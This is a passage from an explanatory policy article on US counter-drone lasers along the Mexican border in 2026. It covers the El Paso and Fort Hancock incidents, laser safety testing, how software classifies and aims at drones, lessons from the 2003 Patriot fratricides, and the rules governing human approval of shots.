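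Officials disagree about what the laser hit. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that the government had stopped an incursion by cartel drones and that "the threat has been neutralized." An unnamed official told NPR that the target now appeared to be a mylar balloon, according to Michigan Public's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026). Two officials told The Intercept that the laser had destroyed a balloon and might also have damaged a cartel drone, apparently in separate events. Later that month, the Associated Press report *‘Our heads are exploding’* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) said that the laser had hit nothing. The balloon account is the best supported because several news organizations heard it from officials with no obvious reason to invent it, although those officials were anonymous.

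The government's explanations of the closure also conflict. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem called the firing a joint mission but added that agencies were still working on communication, according to PBS NewsHour's *Laser incident that caused El Paso airspace closure was 'joint agency' mission* (2026). Duffy did not think communication was the problem. Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told senators that the agencies had coordinated for 14 months and that the law did not require FAA approval. But FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said in a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated."

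*Duckworth Demands Joint Investigation into Trump Administration's Failures* (2026), from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office, presents these statements together. Ditlevson may be right that the FAA has no veto, but Duckworth points out that the same law requires the Pentagon and the FAA to assess the risk to aircraft first. The FAA says it never received the data to do so.

### A drone from the wrong agency

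The second mistake happened near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles southeast of El Paso, on 25 or 26 February (accounts differ). Soldiers saw a small drone in military airspace and brought it down, but it belonged to CBP. The Pentagon, CBP and the FAA later called the drone "seemingly threatening" in a joint statement quoted in *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small* (Altman and Newdick, 2026). A preliminary Pentagon report found that CBP had not told the military it was flying there, according to Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*. The FAA widened its flight restrictions in the area until 24 June, though commercial flights continued.

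In a classified briefing for Congress on 4 March, the agencies admitted to serious failures. Senator Maria Cantwell described the briefing in a letter and wrote that using the laser without adequate FAA coordination had "likely violated the law" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate jointly. No findings had become public by early December.

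Automation would have helped with at most one of the three failures in February. In the first, software that compared radar, thermal and wind data might have recognized the balloon when a tired officer did not, because a balloon drifts with the wind and has no warm motors or spinning rotors. At Fort Hancock, the soldiers correctly identified the object as a drone, but they needed a shared list of flights, not a better camera, to learn that a friendly agency was flying it. The El Paso closure was a dispute between two agencies, which no classifier could have settled.

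### What a laser does to a drone, and beyond it

A counter-drone laser heats its target, so the operator has to keep the beam on one spot until a critical part fails, such as the wiring, a sensor or a motor housing. Iain Boyd, an engineer at the University of Colorado, told Scientific American that current systems probably have tens of kilowatts of power (*How antidrone lasers work*). The El Paso weapon was a LOCUST, made by AeroVironment, and the Army has been buying several versions of it, according to Trevithick (2026) in *This Is The LOCUST Laser That Reportedly Prompted Closing El Paso's Airspace*.

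The laser appeals mostly because it is cheap to fire. AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, puts the cost of a shot at about $3, compared with $4 million for a Patriot missile. The laser can also keep firing as long as it has power and cooling. However, the low cost removes one reason to hesitate, since an officer with a $480,000 Stinger has to consider whether a blip is worth the expense.

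The main danger is that the beam continues past the target. In October 2024, Jason Mayes of US Northern Command, which coordinates domestic counter-drone work, worried about the beam's effect on aircraft, satellites and "hikers up on a hill." A very shiny target, such as a foil balloon, can also scatter the light.

A laser beam that misses a drone is a greater danger to the eyes of an airliner's pilots than to the aircraft's skin. Suppose a 20-kilowatt laser uses a mirror 30 cm wide to focus its beam on a drone 1 km away. If the beam misses, it spreads out beyond the focus. At 10 km from the laser, it is about 2.7 meters wide and delivers roughly 3.5 kilowatts per square meter, ignoring losses in the air. That is only three or four times as strong as bright sunlight, so it would not burn through an aircraft's skin. But it is tens of times the usual safety limit for eyes, because the lens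 of an eye concentrates the beam on a tiny point of the retina. Most of these lasers emit infrared light, so a pilot would not see the beam and would not know to look away.

The FAA worries about the danger lasers pose to an aircraft's crew as well as its structure, while people who call the danger exaggerated are usually referring to the structure. Pilots reported 12,840 laser strikes in 2024, mostly from handheld pointers far weaker than a laser weapon.

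### The desert test and the safety agreement

The Pentagon tested a laser of this type, the Army Multi-Purpose High Energy Laser, for the FAA and other agencies at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 7 and 8 March. DefenseScoop's *Inside a ‘first of its kind’ counter-drone laser test* (2026) describes two main experiments. In one, the team fired at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767 for up to eight seconds from the weapon's maximum effective range, and the military reported no structural damage.

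In the other, aircraft flew behind simulated targets to show that the laser shuts off when it detects ADS-B, the position signal that airliners broadcast. A more persuasive demonstration was unplanned. The laser was tracking a practice target without firing when it suddenly shut down. The team found that an airliner bound for Albuquerque, far beyond the weapon's range, had crossed within about one degree of its line of aim.

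The FAA and the Pentagon announced a safety agreement on 10 April. *FAA, DOW sign landmark safety agreement to protect southern border* (JBSA News, 2026) reports their conclusion that the laser does not pose "undue risk" to passenger aircraft. Outsiders cannot check this because the military has released neither the test results nor the agreement, which DefenseScoop requested for *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026). Tests on an empty fuselage on the ground would also not show how the laser affects pilots, and tests at maximum range would not show the damage it could do at short range, where the beam is stronger.

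The automatic shut-off is still a good design. It can only stop a shot, so if it fails, the worst result is usually that a drone gets away. It is much less useful for aircraft that aren't broadcasting, and military helicopters sometimes don't broadcast. It also wouldn't have prevented either of the February mistakes, because a balloon transmits nothing and American rules generally bar small drones from using ADS-B, since thousands of them would crowd the channel.

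The laser returned to the border in the summer. Soldiers used it to stop three drones in the Rio Grande Valley on the night of 25 August, though officials did not at first say which country's airspace the drones were in (Corpi, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*, 2026). By early September the total was 11, and the military said the number of drones probing the border in the valley had fallen by about 75% (CBS News, *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*, 2026).

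That figure is impressive for less than two weeks, but hard to interpret. The military has said there are more than 1,000 incursions a month along the whole border, so 11 losses could not cause such a fall directly. Most of it would have to come from smugglers grounding their drones or moving to another stretch of the river. Counting incursions in the neighboring sectors over several months would show which. The government has also not said how it confirmed that the 11 drones belonged to cartels, which matters after what happened in February.

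### What the software does

Current defenses use artificial intelligence for four main jobs, and it does some of them much better than others.

**Classifying tracks.** Software labels each moving object as a drone, a bird or something else, often with a confidence score. Classification is the weakest of the four so far, as the DHS radar trials showed, though combining several sensors helps.

When several drones are in the air, the software ranks them by how soon each could reach something important. It calculates this from speed and direction, which sensors measure fairly well. But a news drone and an armed drone heading for the same stage get the same rank unless someone supplies more information.

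No one can keep a laser aimed at a moving drone by hand for several seconds. AeroVironment (2026) says that a LOCUST operator uses a video game controller while software guides the hand "to snap to the target." This is marketing, but it gives a fair idea of how a person picks the target and the machine holds the beam on it. Officials have reported 11 successes on the border without saying how many attempts there were.

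Computer-aided rifle sights have a less encouraging record. These sights follow a drone with a camera and calculate how far ahead of it to shoot. In December 2025, German soldiers with one of these sights fired at a drone over a base and missed. The miss shows that buying the sight does not guarantee a hit, but a single failure is too little evidence to tell whether the sight, the distance or the shooters were to blame.

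**Software that steers interceptor drones** usually takes over for the last part of the chase, when the target is large enough in the interceptor's camera for the software to follow. Pilots fly many of Ukraine's interceptors for most or all of the way, so the thousands of aircraft those interceptors have destroyed do not show how well the software works.

Software thus seems better at hitting a chosen target than at identifying it. Both February mistakes were misidentifications. Accurate aiming makes such mistakes worse, because if a weapon often missed, its operator might have time to notice that the target was a balloon.

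### Approving a shot and vetoing one

A person can supervise an automated weapon through approval, where it fires only if the person agrees, or through a veto, where it fires unless the person stops it in time. If the operator is distracted, confused or cut off, only the weapon with a veto will fire.

Officials often obscure the difference between the two by saying a human is "in control." According to Just Security, people use the terms for semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons interchangeably, which can lead to dangerous oversights when armies deploy these weapons.

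The best evidence comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where crews of the American Patriot air defense system shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people aboard. In one case, requiring human approval to fire did not prevent the mistake, while the other shows the weakness of relying on a human veto.

On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait was tracking a British Tornado jet on its way back to base. The battery's software classified the jet as a radar-homing missile. The jet's identification system, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working. The crew had about a minute to decide and no data link to check with headquarters. They approved the shot. A British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, and that crews had trained more to recognize threats than to spot false alarms.

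On 2 April, Patriot operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. According to later accounts, an officer ordered the launchers made ready but intended to wait before firing. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The supposed missile was a US Navy F/A-18. The crew could still have stopped the system from firing, but they did not realize they needed to.

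A Pentagon science panel concluded in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Relying on automation would have made sense against a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms against nine real missiles. Nearly every drone over an American city is harmless, so the ratio of harmless aircraft to real threats is far more lopsided there.

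Overtrust is hard to train away because the software is usually right. If software wrongly marked 20 harmless drones as threats in a year, an operator who judged each one independently from the camera picture might catch 16, leaving four wrongful shots. An operator who had seen the software be right for months might catch only four, leaving 16. Both operators approve every shot that is fired, so a rule that requires only approval would count them as equally safe.

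People make terrible identification mistakes without software. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) uses a misidentification during a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan to argue for keeping human judgment in autonomous weapons. The example could also support the opposite view, since a machine might have avoided the error, but a machine that made it would not have felt responsible or learned the same lesson. Software errors can also occur on a larger scale than one exhausted platoon's mistake, because a flaw in widely used software can appear at every site that runs it.

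### If outsiders got in

Hackers can attack networked defenses, and the damage would depend on what they reached. Reading a camera feed would reveal what guards can see, and altering it could hide a drone or show one that isn't there. Control of the weapon itself would be much worse, because the attacker could then use a laser or a fleet of interceptors already in place.

There is little public evidence for the worst case. In June 2026 an Iranian-linked group claimed to have broken into the FBI's World Cup drone feeds, but the footage it showed was marketing material from 2024. In 2015 a German magazine reported that a Patriot battery in Turkey had carried out unexplained commands, but the defense ministry disputed the account. False claims can still do harm, because a police chief who believes one may switch off a working system during an event.

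Smaller breaches are well documented. In 2009 American forces found that Iraqi insurgents had been using cheap commercial software to watch unencrypted video from US drones, though they could not steer the aircraft. Researchers showed that the Unitree robot flaws allowed more than viewing, because one shared secret could give control of many machines.

These cases suggest a fairly simple precaution. A defense system can share its images and tracks over a network while keeping the command to fire on a separate circuit that requires a person at the site. This would slow a central commander, but it would stop a remote intruder from firing every weapon at once.

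### Misuse by the people in charge

A counter-drone system also records where drones fly and often where their pilots stand. At a protest, some of those pilots will be journalists or demonstrators. Altman reports that the guidance Hegseth signed in December 2025 lets the Pentagon share drone tracks and sensor data with the Homeland Security and Justice departments, and allows trained contractors to operate the equipment. Sharing tracks could have prevented the Fort Hancock mistake, but it also lets more officials look up who was filming what.

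Police have already misused airspace rules to avoid cameras. During the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, the FAA restricted flights over the area, officially for safety. In recordings that the Associated Press later obtained, FAA officials acknowledged that local police mainly wanted to keep news helicopters away. A city with its own jammers could do something similar to a journalist's drone without the FAA's help. The interim federal rule might not prevent this, because it only bans using these powers "solely" against protected activity.

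The use of counter-drone weapons against crowds is a more remote danger. Most counter-drone equipment, such as jammers, is poorly suited to hurting people, but lasers and guns can injure them. Officials have at least asked about directed energy for crowds. In June 2020, shortly before federal officers cleared protesters from a park near the White House, a military police officer asked whether the District of Columbia's National Guard had a "heat ray," a device that causes a burning feeling on the skin. The Guard did not, and a defense official later called the question a routine check of inventory.

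Automating the operator's job would increase this risk by removing someone who could refuse an unlawful order. A commander who wants to do something plainly unlawful usually needs several people to go along with it, and any of them can refuse or talk to a reporter. The interim rule protects an operator who declines to fire in good faith, but that protection would have no effect if software replaced the operator.

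### Who has to decide, under which rule

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons does not require a person to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09, last updated in 2023, requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a commander may exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and how to switch the weapon on, without controlling it manually.

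The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts weapons that defend an occupied base against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they shoot at objects, not people. These weapons must still pass the ordinary tests. An automatic anti-drone gun at Fort Bliss could probably qualify for the exemption, even if its operator could only veto its shots.

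| Rule | Whom it binds | Must a person approve each shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The military | No |
| The 2018 counter-drone law | Homeland Security and Justice Department officers | It requires a credible threat but does not mention automation |
| Interim rule of July 2026 | Certified state and local officers | In effect, yes |

The interim rule is stricter because its credible-threat test calls for a certified operator's own judgment about a particular drone. A weapon that fired by itself could hardly meet that condition. The rule does less to prevent overtrust in the software, since an operator might conclude that a drone is dangerous mainly because the software labels it a threat. Agencies could reduce this risk by requiring the operator to name one sign of danger other than the software's label, such as a visible attachment.

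Neither the directive nor the interim rule governed the CBP officers at El Paso. The directive applies to the military's staff, so it shaped the design of the borrowed laser but not how another department's officers used it. The interim rule covers state and local police, and it did not yet exist. The 2018 law did require a credible threat, but officers can meet that standard with a reasonable belief that turns out to be false.

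The military may soon loosen its rules. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a rushed revision could shorten testing and weaken human judgment, endangering American troops and their allies. The update was still pending in July. In November, Hegseth also issued guidance to speed up the approval and purchase of counter-drone weapons. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the guidance as an attempt to reform a historically slow process.

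Congress, however, might stop presidents from removing the human-judgment requirement by memorandum. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft of the annual defense bill would write the requirement into law. But the draft keeps the word "appropriate," so it would still allow a human veto in place of human approval.

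### When there is no time to ask

Supporters of automated defense reply that a swarm would leave no time for a person to decide. Warships have had guns with automatic modes for decades because a missile skimming the sea may leave the crew only seconds to react. A city might one day face dozens of drones arriving together from different directions, some of them with no control link to jam. If a person had to approve the response to each drone, they argue, the defense would fail before the operator had finished.

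The argument is sound for a large enough attack, but it does not follow that the software should choose the targets. For example, a team might have 90 seconds to respond, as World Cup teams did, with a laser that needs five seconds to disable each drone and a person who needs five seconds to approve each shot. This example ignores the time it takes to turn the laser.

- With separate approval for every drone, the laser can stop nine.
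- With no approval at all, it can stop 18.
- If the person approves the whole group at once, it can stop 17.

A single decision about the group therefore recovers nearly all the lost time. This method also fits the directive's category of semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage a specific group of targets that an operator has selected. But the weapon also hits any harmless drone in the group, so the method suits closed airspace where the defenders already know which aircraft belong.

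Fully automatic fire makes more sense at a base in a war zone than in an American city. Six American service members died in an Iranian drone attack early in the 2026 war, and a commander there has good reason to fear another attack more than an occasional mistake. For now, a hundred drones flying in formation over an American city at night are almost certainly part of a light show. None of the domestic plots described earlier involved anything like a swarm, and the alleged White House group had one drone.
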